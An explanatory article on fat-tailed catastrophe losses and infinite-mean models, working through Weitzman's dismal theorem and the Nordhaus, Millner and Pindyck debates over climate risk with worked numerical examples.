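# Fat-Tailed Catastrophe Losses and the Dismal Theorem

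## What does it mean for a loss to have no finite average?

Catastrophe losses are fat-tailed when their probability falls so slowly with size that a few enormous events can cause more damage than all the others combined. Examples include losses from earthquakes, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In some statistical models of these events, the average loss is infinite. This makes the risk hard to price, because an insurer usually bases a premium on the average claim, and a government weighing a safety measure against its cost needs the average damage the measure would prevent.

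The economist Martin Weitzman made the problem widely known in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Using climate change as his example, he argued that ordinary uncertainty about the structure of a probability model is enough to make the expected cost of a catastrophe infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. Models with an infinite average already had a longer history in insurance and finance, and their use has since spread. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) lists natural disasters, bank operating failures, cyber losses, corporate fraud and pandemics among their applications.

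### Averages, quantiles and tails

A loss distribution gives the probability of each possible size of loss. For catastrophes, the most convenient form is the exceedance probability, P(L > x), which is the chance that the loss L is larger than x. As x grows, this chance falls from 100% towards zero. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the losses are large and the probabilities small.

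Reading the curve in reverse, from a probability to a loss, gives a quantile. Half of all outcomes exceed the median, and one in a hundred exceeds the 99% quantile. Every loss distribution has quantiles, and they are finite at any probability below 100%. The average (also called the "mean" or "expected value") is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. This sum can grow without limit as losses farther out in the tail are included.

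The St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle, shows how a quantity can have no finite average. A player tosses a fair coin until the first tail, and wins $2 if the tail comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chances of these prizes are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so each prize adds $1 to the average. The list of prizes has no end, so the average is infinite, although every prize is finite. Chen and Wang (2024) remark in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

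### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for losses of this kind is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x of at least m.

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail index, sets how fast the tail falls. Doubling x cuts the chance of a loss exceeding x to a quarter of its previous value if α is 2, but only to about 71% if α is 0.5. The factor is the same whether x starts at $1 million or $1 billion. A tail with this property, at least for large enough x, is a power law.

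The average follows by integration. Differentiating the formula gives the probability density, α m^α x^(−α−1). Multiplying by x and integrating from m up to some large amount H gives the part of the average that comes from losses no bigger than H:

α m^α ∫ x^(−α) dx, taken from m to H.

Everything now depends on what happens as H increases.

- If α is greater than one, the integral levels off, and the average is αm/(α−1). With m at $1 million, that is $2 million for α = 2 and $11 million for α = 1.1.
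- If α is exactly one, the integral gives m ln(H/m), which grows without limit but very slowly. Losses up to $1 trillion contribute only about $14 million.
- If α is less than one, the result is α m^α (H^(1−α) − m^(1−α))/(1−α). The power of H is positive, so the contribution keeps growing at a real pace and never levels off.

So the average is infinite exactly when α is one or less, the condition that Vincent (2025) gives in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* for the same distribution. Even a simple calculation can produce such a loss model. For example, one divided by a number picked uniformly at random between zero and one follows a Pareto distribution with α equal to one.

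The calculations from here on use a Pareto loss with α = 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million. With amounts in millions of dollars, the chance that the loss exceeds x is 1/√x, and losses up to H contribute √H − 1 to the average.

| Loss | Chance of exceeding it | Contribution to the average from losses up to this size |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million (the median) | 50% | $1 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $9 million |
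| $10 billion (the 99% quantile) | 1% | $99 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $999 million |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | about $10 billion |

From the second row down, each step makes the loss a hundred times larger but only ten times rarer, so its contribution to the average grows about tenfold. The later rows can therefore never be ignored. The example also has no typical size for a "large" loss, because a loss that passes any given level has an even chance of exceeding four times that level.

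Extreme value statistics, the study of maxima and tails, usually reports the shape parameter ξ = 1/α instead of α. This is because, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and ξ determines the tail of that distribution. The average is infinite when ξ is one or more, and the running example has ξ = 2. Some authors, including Vincent, call α itself the shape parameter, so readers who go to the sources should check which number is meant.

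### What it does to the data

Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but if the loss has an infinite mean, we lose the reason for trusting that average. The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of independent observations approaches the true mean as observations accumulate, provided that mean is finite. Chen and Wang note that when the mean is infinite, the sample average goes to infinity instead. Averaging a million simulated losses has the same problem because it relies on the same law.

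In the running example, the largest of 100 independent losses has an even chance of exceeding about $21 billion, and the largest of 1,000 has an even chance of exceeding about $2.1 trillion. Losses of those sizes add $210 million to the average of the smaller sample and $2.1 billion to the average of the larger, so ten times the data gives an average roughly ten times as high. Between record losses, though, the average drifts downward, sometimes for a long time, and an analyst who looks at it during such a stretch could easily conclude that it was converging.

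A single event also dominates the total. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the relevant results. When α is below one, the expected ratio of the total to the largest loss tends to 1/(1−α) as the sample grows. This limit is 2 in the running example, so the total is on average only about twice the largest loss, whether there are a thousand losses or a million. The ratio still varies from one sample to the next, however large the samples are. If the mean is finite, the largest loss's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

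A single loss can also dominate an extraordinarily high total when the average loss is finite. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) shows that, for power-law tails with α between 0 and 2, such totals, called *large deviations*, are almost always due to one term. That range includes losses with a finite average, so a catastrophic year that consists of one catastrophe is weak evidence of an infinite mean. Better evidence would be a largest loss whose share of the total does not shrink toward zero as the records lengthen.

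The border at α = 1 is also less sharp in practice than in theory. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) considers the Pareto distribution behind the "80/20" rule, under which 20% of the people own 80% of the land. Its tail index is slightly above one, so the mean exists and the law of large numbers applies. But Taleb calculates that the sample average needs about 100 billion observations to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. No catastrophe record contains close to 100 billion observations.

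### Thin tails, lognormals and power laws

In a thin-tailed distribution, of which the normal distribution (the bell curve) is the standard example, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that the average is always finite. Taleb illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with pairs of people. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the likeliest split is 2.05 metres each, but if they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the likeliest split is close to $36 million for one and almost nothing for the other. Losses in the running example behave like wealth. The chance that a given loss exceeds $20 billion is about 1 in 140, far higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance that two independent losses both exceed $10 billion.

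A normal curve and a fat-tailed curve can agree in the middle and still give enormously different probabilities for extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a normal and a Pareto curve to the upper half of the range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves put a 50% chance on more than 3°C and a 15% chance on more than 4.5°C. The Pareto curve puts a 1.4% chance on more than 10°C, while the normal curve puts the chance at less than one in a million. An infinite average in a Pareto model requires a fat tail, but a fat tail is far from enough to guarantee one. Weitzman's Pareto curve has a tail index of about 3, so its average is finite.

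The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, lies between these two. It can closely resemble a power law over a limited range, but its average is always finite. A lognormal with the running example's median of $4 million and 99% quantile of $10 billion has an average of about $1.1 billion. Its chance of a loss above $1 trillion is about 0.01%, a ninth of the Pareto figure. Its chance of a loss above $100 trillion is roughly 1 in 5 million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the Pareto. Two models can therefore have the same median and 99% quantile even though only one has a finite average, because whether the average is finite depends on losses that hardly anyone has observed.

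The term "fat" has no generally accepted definition for these tails, as Nordhaus (2010) observed in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He described one scheme in which the normal distribution has a "medium" tail and only distributions with a maximum have thin ones. In 2009 Weitzman called a tail fat if it falls more slowly than exponentially, which includes the lognormal, but in his 2011 article he used the word only for tails that fall as a power law or more slowly. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of environmental economics, also use "fat" for power laws and call the lognormal "heavy" instead. From here on, a fat tail is one that falls as a power law or more slowly, and Weitzman's wider definition appears under his name where an argument needs it.

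### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers summarise the tail of a loss with two measures. Value at Risk, or VaR, is just a quantile. At level p it is the smallest amount t for which P(L ≤ t) is at least p. For a Pareto loss this works out as

VaR at level p = m/(1−p)^(1/α),

which for the running example gives $100 million at 90%, $10 billion at 99% and $1 trillion at 99.9%. The figures are large, but they are finite and anyone can compute them. VaR carries no information about how bad things get beyond the chosen level.

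Expected shortfall, or ES, fills that gap by averaging the VaR over all the levels above p:

ES at level p = (1/(1−p)) ∫ VaR at level u du, taken from u = p to u = 1.

For a continuous distribution such as the Pareto, expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond the VaR. If α is greater than one, it equals the VaR times α/(α−1), which is twice the VaR when α is 2 and eleven times the VaR when α is 1.1. If α is one or less, the integral diverges at every level p, whether 95% or 99%, because the losses beyond any quantile still include the part of the tail that makes the average infinite.

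A capital requirement requires a firm to hold enough of its own funds to absorb losses up to a stated level. If regulators set that level using expected shortfall, they cannot get a finite number for a loss like the running example.

### Why use such a model in a finite world?

The amount of money in the world is finite, so no financial loss can be infinite, and neither can the average of such losses. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit recorded losses better than finite-mean models do. One of their cases is the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where roughly the top 5% of recorded costs follow a power law with a tail index of about 0.85. The curve describes costs within the recorded range and does not imply that a fire could cost an unlimited amount. As Conte and Kelly explain, an estimate of an infinite average means in practice that the data contain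 few or no observations near the upper bound, whatever that may be.

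## How does the dismal theorem arrive at an infinite expected cost?

The earlier models with infinite averages had a fat tail from the start. Weitzman begins with a thin-tailed model, the normal distribution, and gets a fat tail by accounting for uncertainty about how wide the bell curve is. The infinite expected cost he derives is in utility, the economist's measure of how much a level of consumption is worth to the person who has it. The same mathematics can make an average loss in dollars infinite without any assumption about utility.

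### The price of a guaranteed unit of consumption

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1. Future consumption after climate damage is C, and the model uses its logarithm, Y = ln C. If future consumption equals today's, Y is zero. If it is half of today's, Y is about −0.7, and as it approaches zero, Y falls towards minus infinity.

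Utility takes a form that economists use constantly:

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η is relative risk aversion. The value of a little extra consumption, or marginal utility, is the derivative of this formula, C^(−η), which is the same as exp(−ηY). With η = 2, a person living on half of today's consumption values an extra unit four times as much as a person today does. A person living on 1% of it values the extra unit 10,000 times as much.

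Now suppose that someone today could buy one extra unit of consumption for the future, guaranteed whatever happens. The most they would pay for it, in units of present consumption, is

E[M] = β ∫ exp(−ηy) f(y) dy, taken over all y,

where f is the probability density of Y, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount for having to wait. Weitzman uses this price as his measure of what uncertainty about the future costs. The more likely the terrible futures are, the more a guaranteed unit is worth.

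If Y is normal with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

E[M] = β exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

For example, with η = 2, μ = 0, s = 0.5 and no discounting, the price is e^0.5, or about 1.65 units today for one unit later. Multiplying a normal density by exp(−ηy) gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted down by ηs² (only 0.5 here), so the sum stays finite. Futures in which consumption is below 13% of today's level contribute about a thousandth of the price, so ignoring them would barely change it.

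### When the spread has to be estimated

The formula assumes that s is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Weitzman starts with a prior (a distribution for s before seeing any data) and updates it by Bayes' rule using n independent observations of Y. His prior is proportional to s^(−k), because a prior that does not depend on the units of measurement must be a power of s. A larger k puts less weight on large values of s, so k loosely represents the strength of prior knowledge. The textbook choice for someone who knows nothing about s is k = 1.

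To keep the algebra short, suppose that μ is known, and let v be the average squared distance of the observations from μ. The probability of the data for a given s is proportional to s^(−n) exp(−nv/2s²). Multiplying by the prior gives the updated distribution of s, called the posterior:

p(s) ∝ s^(−(n+k)) exp(−nv/2s²).

The density for the next outcome, the posterior-predictive distribution, is an average of bell curves of every width, weighted by this posterior:

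f(y) ∝ ∫ (1/s) exp(−(y−μ)²/2s²) p(s) ds.

The two exponentials combine into exp(−A/2s²), with A = nv + (y−μ)². Substituting s = √A × t takes A out of the integral and leaves A^(−(n+k)/2) in front of a constant. So

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y−μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2).

This is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but far from the centre its density falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). The number of "degrees of freedom", ν, describes how close a Student-t is to the normal. In the usual convention the density falls as |y|^(−(ν+1)), so ν is n+k−1 here. Weitzman's 2009 article gives ν as n+k, a slip that has no effect on the result. An earlier draft, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), sets k to 1 and finds n degrees of freedom, which agrees with the usual convention.

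In the integral for E[M], the factor exp(−ηy) grows exponentially as y goes to minus infinity, while f(y) shrinks only as a power. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral diverges. A larger n makes f(y) shrink faster, but still only as a power, so E[M] is infinite for every finite n.

The divergence can also be shown without the Student-t. For each fixed s, the price is finite and proportional to exp(½η²s²). The posterior weights used to average these prices fall about as fast as s^(−(n+k)). Between s = 3 and s = 5, the price rises by a factor of about 80 trillion if η = 2, while the posterior weight falls by a factor of at most 8 million if n+k = 31. Very wide bell curves are extremely improbable after 30 observations, but the price rises so much faster than their probability falls that the average is still infinite.

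Weitzman credits the example to John Geweke, whose *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) argued that with constant relative risk aversion (the utility function above), a change in the distribution or in the prior information can make expected utility cease to exist. *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) separates two cases in Geweke's note. In one, log consumption is Student-t by assumption. In the other, it is normal, but expected utility still fails to exist once people have to learn the parameters from data. Weitzman built on the second case, which is more disturbing because it doesn't assume a fat tail.

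### Beyond the normal distribution

Weitzman's next step was to show that the bell curve is not essential. Let Z be any random variable with mean 0 and variance 1 whose density φ is positive around zero, and set Y = μ + sZ with s unknown. Apart from constants, the price becomes a double integral over z and s that contains the factor

exp(−ηzs) × s^(−(n+k)).

For any negative z, this factor goes to infinity as s grows. The remaining factors, one for each observation, approach the positive constant φ(0), because dividing the observations by a very large s moves them towards zero. So the integral diverges. Weitzman calls this a sketch. For the rigorous version, he relies on a 1999 result by Michael Schwarz that the predictive density has a power-law tail of order n+k whatever the original distribution.

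The theorem therefore covers distributions with no tail at all. Suppose that Y is equally likely to be anywhere within some distance b of μ, and impossible beyond it, but b is unknown. With k = 1 and n observations, of which the farthest lies a distance m from μ, the chance that the next one lies farther away than x is

(1/(n+1)) × (m/x)^n, for any x above m.

After ten observations, the chance that the next deviation is more than twice the largest so far is about 1 in 11,000. Deviations in this model have a strict limit, but the analyst has to infer it, so the predictive distribution still follows a power law.

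The choice of utility function matters a little more. Weitzman's result holds for any function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero. If extra consumption has a finite value to someone who has nothing, that condition fails and the price is finite. Ñíguez and colleagues similarly point out that Geweke's result does not apply if utility is bounded and its expected value is guaranteed to exist.

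Two other ways to avoid the infinite expected cost change the probabilities. One is to use a prior that falls faster than any power of s. Weitzman allows for this in a footnote, but adds that the resulting price could be arbitrarily large and would depend critically on the details of the prior. For normally distributed data, his condition is not quite strong enough. A prior proportional to e^(−s) meets it, but the expected cost is still infinite because exp(½η²s²) grows faster than e^(−s) shrinks. The prior has to fall at least roughly as fast as exp(−cs²), with c large enough.

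The other way to avoid an infinite expected cost is to replace the Student-t distribution. Ñíguez and colleagues use a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which can imitate a heavy tail over the range of the data. They fitted it to 598 months of growth in US consumption, from 1961 to 2011, in which extreme months were much more common than a normal distribution allows. It reproduced the moments of the data (the mean, the spread and so on) better than either the lognormal or the Student-t did. Expected utility is then finite whatever the data, because the normal factor dominates beyond the observed range and makes the density fall rapidly. Fifty years of monthly data are not enough to determine whether the true density falls that way.

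### A floor under consumption

An infinite price is no use to anyone who has to make a decision, so Weitzman makes it finite by adding a floor, D, below which people die. He sets utility at zero for death and subtracts a constant from the earlier formula so that it reaches zero at D:

U(C; D) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η))/(1−η), for C above D.

Weitzman chooses D by borrowing from the economics of safety. People accept small risks of death for money, for example by taking dangerous jobs, and the rate at which they do so is the "value of a statistical life". His version is λ, the extra consumption a person would need per unit of added risk. If λ is 100, someone who faces an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying needs 1% more consumption to be as well off as before.

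A tiny risk q costs the person q × U(1; D) in expected utility, and the compensation λq brings in λq of utility, because marginal utility is 1 when consumption is 1. Setting the two equal gives λ = (D^(1−η) − 1)/(η − 1), and solving for the floor gives

D(λ) = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

This requires η to be above 1. With η below 1, λ could never exceed 1/(1−η), however low the floor. Weitzman takes η = 2 and puts the value of a statistical life very roughly at 100 times annual consumption, which gives a floor of about 0.01, or 1% of today's consumption. He thinks λ should presumably be much higher for a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, and λ = 1,000 gives a floor of about 0.001.

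Theorem 1, the dismal theorem itself, is a statement about this model with the floor in place. Marginal utility now stops rising once consumption reaches D, so the price E[M | λ] is finite for every λ. Weitzman proves that for any given n and k,

E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞.

The price is now finite, but it approaches infinity as λ grows, at a speed that depends on how much data there are. More data bring the price closer to the finite value it would have if s were known, because they make it less likely that consumption could fall anywhere near the floor. A larger λ raises the price by lowering the floor, where a guaranteed unit of consumption is worth more. The table compares the two effects using the earlier example with η = 2, k = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, now estimated from the data. It gives the part of the price that comes from futures in which consumption is at or below the floor.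 The whole price was 1.65 when the standard deviation was known and there was no floor.

| λ | Floor (share of today's consumption) | From the floor, 10 observations | From the floor, 30 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.017 | 0.0000015 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.038 | less than 0.00000001 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 45 | less than 0.0000000001 |

With ten observations, raising λ from 1,000 to 1 million takes the floor's share of the price from negligible to overwhelming. With 30 observations, the floor hardly matters at any λ in the table, and λ would have to exceed 10^18 before the worst futures added even 1 to the price. Enough data makes the worst futures irrelevant for any fixed λ, but the amount needed grows without limit as λ rises, so no amount works for every λ. This is what Weitzman means by "pointwise but nonuniform" convergence.

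He concludes that putting a floor or cutoff in the model only moves the problem, because the answer then depends on a number that nobody knows well. He thinks λ can be known to within a factor of about ten at best. In one of his examples, with η = 2 and λ = 1,000, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With λ = 100, the same formula gives about 33%.

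Both columns of the table are consistent with the theorem, but in one of them the theorem has no practical importance. Weitzman accepts that its relevance has to be judged case by case. He regards an asteroid strike as a risk with plenty of data, from known orbits and past collisions, and climate change as one with little data and little prior knowledge.

### An infinite price without an infinite loss

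The world's expected loss of consumption is a finite number of dollars, because nobody can lose more than 100% of what they consume. But the value of one more unit of consumption goes to infinity as a person's consumption approaches zero.

Even that price is infinite only for the first small amount of guaranteed consumption. Once people are sure of having 1% of today's level, for example, marginal utility cannot exceed 0.01^(−2), so the next unit is worth at most 10,000 units today. Willingness to pay for protection can therefore be finite even when marginal utility is infinite, as the 83% figure illustrates. The theorem is usually summarized as "infinite expected cost", which is accurate only if "cost" means this kind of price.

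The Student-t distribution also has an upper tail, as fat as the lower one. In Weitzman's example, this tail includes futures so rich that expected future consumption, E[e^Y], is infinite. These futures don't undermine his argument, because an extra unit of consumption is worth almost nothing to people that rich. But if Y is the logarithm of a loss in dollars, the upper tail makes the expected loss infinite.

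### The same mechanism in dollars

If an insurer believes its claims are lognormal and knows the parameters, the average claim is finite. If it has to estimate the spread from n past claims, with a prior of the kind that Weitzman uses, the logarithm of the next claim, y, has a Student-t density f(y). The expected claim is the integral of e^y f(y), which diverges for the same reason as E[M], whether or not the insurer is risk-averse.

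Statisticians knew about this problem long before the climate debate. In Bayesian terms, the expected next claim is the average of the lognormal mean over the posterior, and Arnold Zellner noted in 1971 that this average does not exist under a standard diffuse prior. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayes Analysis of the Log-normal Distribution Under Quadratic Loss Function*, describe his result and show that the popular inverse gamma prior has the same defect. They propose a prior whose tail falls exponentially in the variance, and derive a minimum rate of decay below which the average is still infinite. In their simulations, the resulting estimates compare well with established methods. The analyst still has to supply the thin tail that makes the average finite, and Fabrizi and Trivisano warn that the estimates are sensitive to the prior's settings.

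Cassidy, Hamp and Ouyed (2009) found the same divergence in finance in *Pricing European Options with a Log Student's t-Distribution*. A Student-t distribution fits stock returns much better than a normal distribution does, but if the logarithm of a future share price follows a Student-t, the expected share price is infinite, and so is the value of an option to buy the share. They obtained finite option prices by capping the share price or cutting off the distribution.

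If the logarithm of the loss is Student-t with ν degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x. In this respect, these tails are even fatter than those of the Pareto losses described earlier. The average loss is infinite for every ν, but the loss size at which this becomes apparent varies enormously.

Measure losses as multiples of the median, and let the scale of the Student-t be 1. The contribution to the average from losses near e^y is then proportional to

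e^y × (1 + y²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2).

Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the contribution to zero gives y² − (ν+1)y + ν = 0, which factors into (y − 1)(y − ν) = 0. The contribution rises up to y = 1, falls between y = 1 and y = ν, and rises for all larger y. So the divergence begins at a loss of e^ν times the median.

For ν = 5, that is about 150 times the median. The next table shows how the average changes as larger losses are included, for a median loss of $1 million. If the spread were known exactly, the loss would be lognormal and the last column would show $1.65 million in every row.

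| Losses included up to | Chance of a larger loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $148 million | 1 in 490 | $2.3 million |
| $22 billion | 1 in 12,000 | $4.5 million |
| $3.3 trillion | 1 in 84,000 | $25 million |
| $485 trillion | 1 in 350,000 | $515 million |

An insurer using the first row would charge a few million dollars, and one using the last would charge hundreds of millions, although the two rows differ only in events with a probability of about 0.2%.

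For ν = 30, the divergence begins at about 10^13 times the median. With a median of $1 million, that is $10^19, roughly 100,000 times the world's yearly output. Counting only losses up to that point, the average is about $1.7 million, almost the same as if the spread were known. Losses would have to reach about 10^37 times the median before the far tail added another $1 million. The average is still infinite, but only because it includes losses far larger than any that could occur.

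### How much data is enough?

The divergence starts at e^ν times the median loss. If the analyst knows roughly how large a loss could be, then as a rule of thumb ν should exceed the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible loss to the median. For a median of $1 million and a largest loss of $100 trillion, the ratio is 10^8 and its logarithm is about 18.4, so 19 degrees of freedom are enough. Each further observation moves the starting point out by a factor of e. The dismal theorem is correct for every finite sample, but under these assumptions a few dozen observations are enough to move the divergence beyond the largest possible loss.

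The assumptions are generous, though. The first is that the scale is 1, which makes a loss of ten times the median roughly a 1-in-100 event. Catastrophe losses can be much more spread out. The lognormal that matched the running example's median and 99% quantile has a standard deviation of about 3.4 on the logarithmic scale. With a scale that large, the contributions fall over some range only if ν is at least 44. For any smaller ν they keep rising, as they do for the running example's Pareto loss, and the average depends on the largest loss chosen.

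A second assumption is that the observations are independent. Weitzman treats each observation as the findings of one scientific or economic study. For climate sensitivity he counts 22 studies, and he grants that their results are related in complicated ways. Twenty-two studies that share data or methods provide less information than 22 independent observations.

Most importantly, the rule assumes that the spread, s, never changes. More data raise ν in this model because they all measure the same fixed s. If s drifts over time, a long record can show that ν is small. Cassidy and colleagues fitted a Student-t to about 20,000 daily returns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average. If the volatility had been constant but unknown, the degrees of freedom could have been in the thousands, but their estimate was 2.65. For nearly 15,000 daily returns of the S&P 500, it was 3.24. One explanation they offer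 is that market volatility changes slowly and at random. Weitzman thought a changing world was the better description of climate change too, and that it would strengthen his result, but he left it out of the 2009 article to keep the mathematics simple.

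## Does the theorem hold for climate change?

The dispute over the dismal theorem is about whether its assumptions fit climate change, not about its mathematics. Weitzman's main opponent has been William Nordhaus, the economist who built DICE, a widely used model for weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman replied two months later, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the mathematical form he had given them.

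The infinite result is easy to remove, and Weitzman agrees. It is harder to determine how much the finite result still depends on the tail.

### When the tail decides the answer

Nordhaus sorts problems into three classes. Under *tail irrelevance*, the distribution of outcomes makes little or no difference to the best policy. Under *weak tail dominance*, rare events change the best policy a lot, but it converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. Under *strong tail dominance*, the best policy never converges.

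His example is a building code. Suppose planners ignore any earthquake rarer than once in 100 years and decide to ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. Often the distance will hardly change, because the rarer earthquakes don't do enough extra damage to matter. But if the distance keeps growing without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the planners face strong tail dominance and have no best policy. According to the dismal theorem, climate change is a case of strong tail dominance.

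To find out what strong dominance requires, Nordhaus drops the Bayesian machinery and assumes that the density of future consumption c behaves like c^b near zero. A smaller b means more probability close to zero. With η above 1, utility there behaves like −c^(1−η) and marginal utility like c^(−η). Multiplying by the density gives c^(b+1−η) and c^(b−η), and the integral of a power of c down to zero is finite only if the power is above −1. So

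- expected utility is finite if b + 2 − η is above zero, and
- expected marginal utility, which sets Weitzman's price of a guaranteed unit of consumption, is finite if b + 1 − η is above zero.

With η = 2 and b = 1.5, the two expressions are 1.5 and 0.5, so both expectations are finite. With η = 3.5 and b = 1, they are −0.5 and −1.5, so neither expectation is finite. With η = 3 and b = 1.5, expected utility is finite but the price of a guaranteed unit is infinite.

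Nordhaus concludes that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem to hold unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He also notes that his power law applies to consumption, while Weitzman's applies to its logarithm. In Weitzman's model, the chance of consumption below c shrinks more slowly than any power of c, which corresponds to b = −1 and makes expected marginal utility infinite for every positive η. The two economists disagree about which b describes the world, though they agree about what follows from a given b.

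### From warming to lost consumption

Climate scientists estimate temperatures, so calculating b requires a damage function, a formula for how much consumption a given amount of warming destroys. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) shows that if warming has a power-law tail with tail index α, and consumption falls in proportion to warming raised to the power −γ when warming is large, then b equals α/γ − 1. Expected utility is finite if η is below 1 + α/γ, and expected marginal utility is finite if η is below α/γ.

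The table applies these conditions to two temperature tails and two damage functions. The first tail comes from a formula by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, in which climate sensitivity is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2°C, divided by 1 − f, where f is the strength of the feedbacks. Melting ice is one such feedback, because it leaves a darker surface that absorbs more heat. Values of f near 1 give enormous warming, and if f follows a bell curve, the tail index is 1. The second tail is the Pareto curve from Weitzman's 2011 article, with an index of about 3. The damage function in DICE has γ = 2. The other is steeper, with a γ of about 6.7 that Millner takes from another paper by Weitzman.

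| Tail index of warming | γ | Expected utility finite if η is below | Expected marginal utility finite if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

Economists commonly set η at 2 or 3. At η = 2, expected marginal utility is infinite in every row, and expected utility is finite only in the third row.

The conditions describe only what happens in the limit, so they support Weitzman less than they appear to. With DICE's damage function, consumption does not fall to 1% of its normal level until warming reaches about 200°C. Any divergence in the two rows with γ = 2 therefore comes from temperatures that no one believes possible.

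Weitzman agrees that a fat temperature tail has little effect unless damages at high temperatures are much worse than DICE's. He objects that economists chose the DICE damage formula for convenience and fitted it to small temperature changes. At 10°C of warming, the formula gives a loss of 19% of output. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave the world 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. He thinks this is implausibly mild, and cites an estimate that at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat and humidity would at times kill a healthy person within about six hours. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) uses a formula under which 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption, and no observations exist that could show which formula is right.

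### Should utility fall without limit?

The most common objection to the theorem is that its utility function is unrealistic when consumption is near zero. Nordhaus imagines that the world could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce everyone's consumption to zero. With η above 1, the utility of zero consumption is minus infinity, so the world should pay whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves this way, and Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

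Pindyck compares expected marginal utility under two distributions for warming of T degrees, a thin-tailed exponential and a Pareto with a tail index of 4/3. Each gives about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto. In his model, consumption after warming is 1/(1+T), so marginal utility is (1+T)² when η = 2. Without an upper limit, its expected value is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table gives the results of his formulas for several such temperatures.

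| Marginal utility stops rising at | Its highest value (today = 1) | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 81 | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 121 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 441 | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 2,601 | 13.0 | 39.3 |

The first row supports one of Pindyck's more surprising claims, that a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The exponential distribution gives a higher chance of moderate warming, between about 2 and 4°C, and when the limit is low, that matters more than the far tail.

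But the last column also supports Weitzman. As the limit rises, the exponential result barely moves, while the Pareto result more than triples. Weitzman used the value of a statistical life to derive a floor of 1% of today's consumption. That floor implies a highest marginal utility of 10,000, which makes the Pareto result about 63. This is about five times the thin-tailed figure, though still far from infinite, and it depends on a guess about how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to people who have almost nothing.

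Weitzman answers the objection as he did for his own floor, saying that the result is finite but depends on where the limit is. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his models, so if it fails at extremes, those models' results are fragile too. In his 2011 article, Weitzman calls infinity "a side show" that distracted people from the result's sensitivity to the limit.

Weitzman also tries bounding the loss using the value of a statistical life, which in the United States is roughly $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his Pareto curve would give about a 1 in 20 chance of warming eventually exceeding 10°C. If such warming killed everyone, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. He acknowledges two flaws in this estimate. The deaths would come centuries from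 now, which lowers the figure, and the end of humanity may be worse than the sum of individual deaths, which would raise it.

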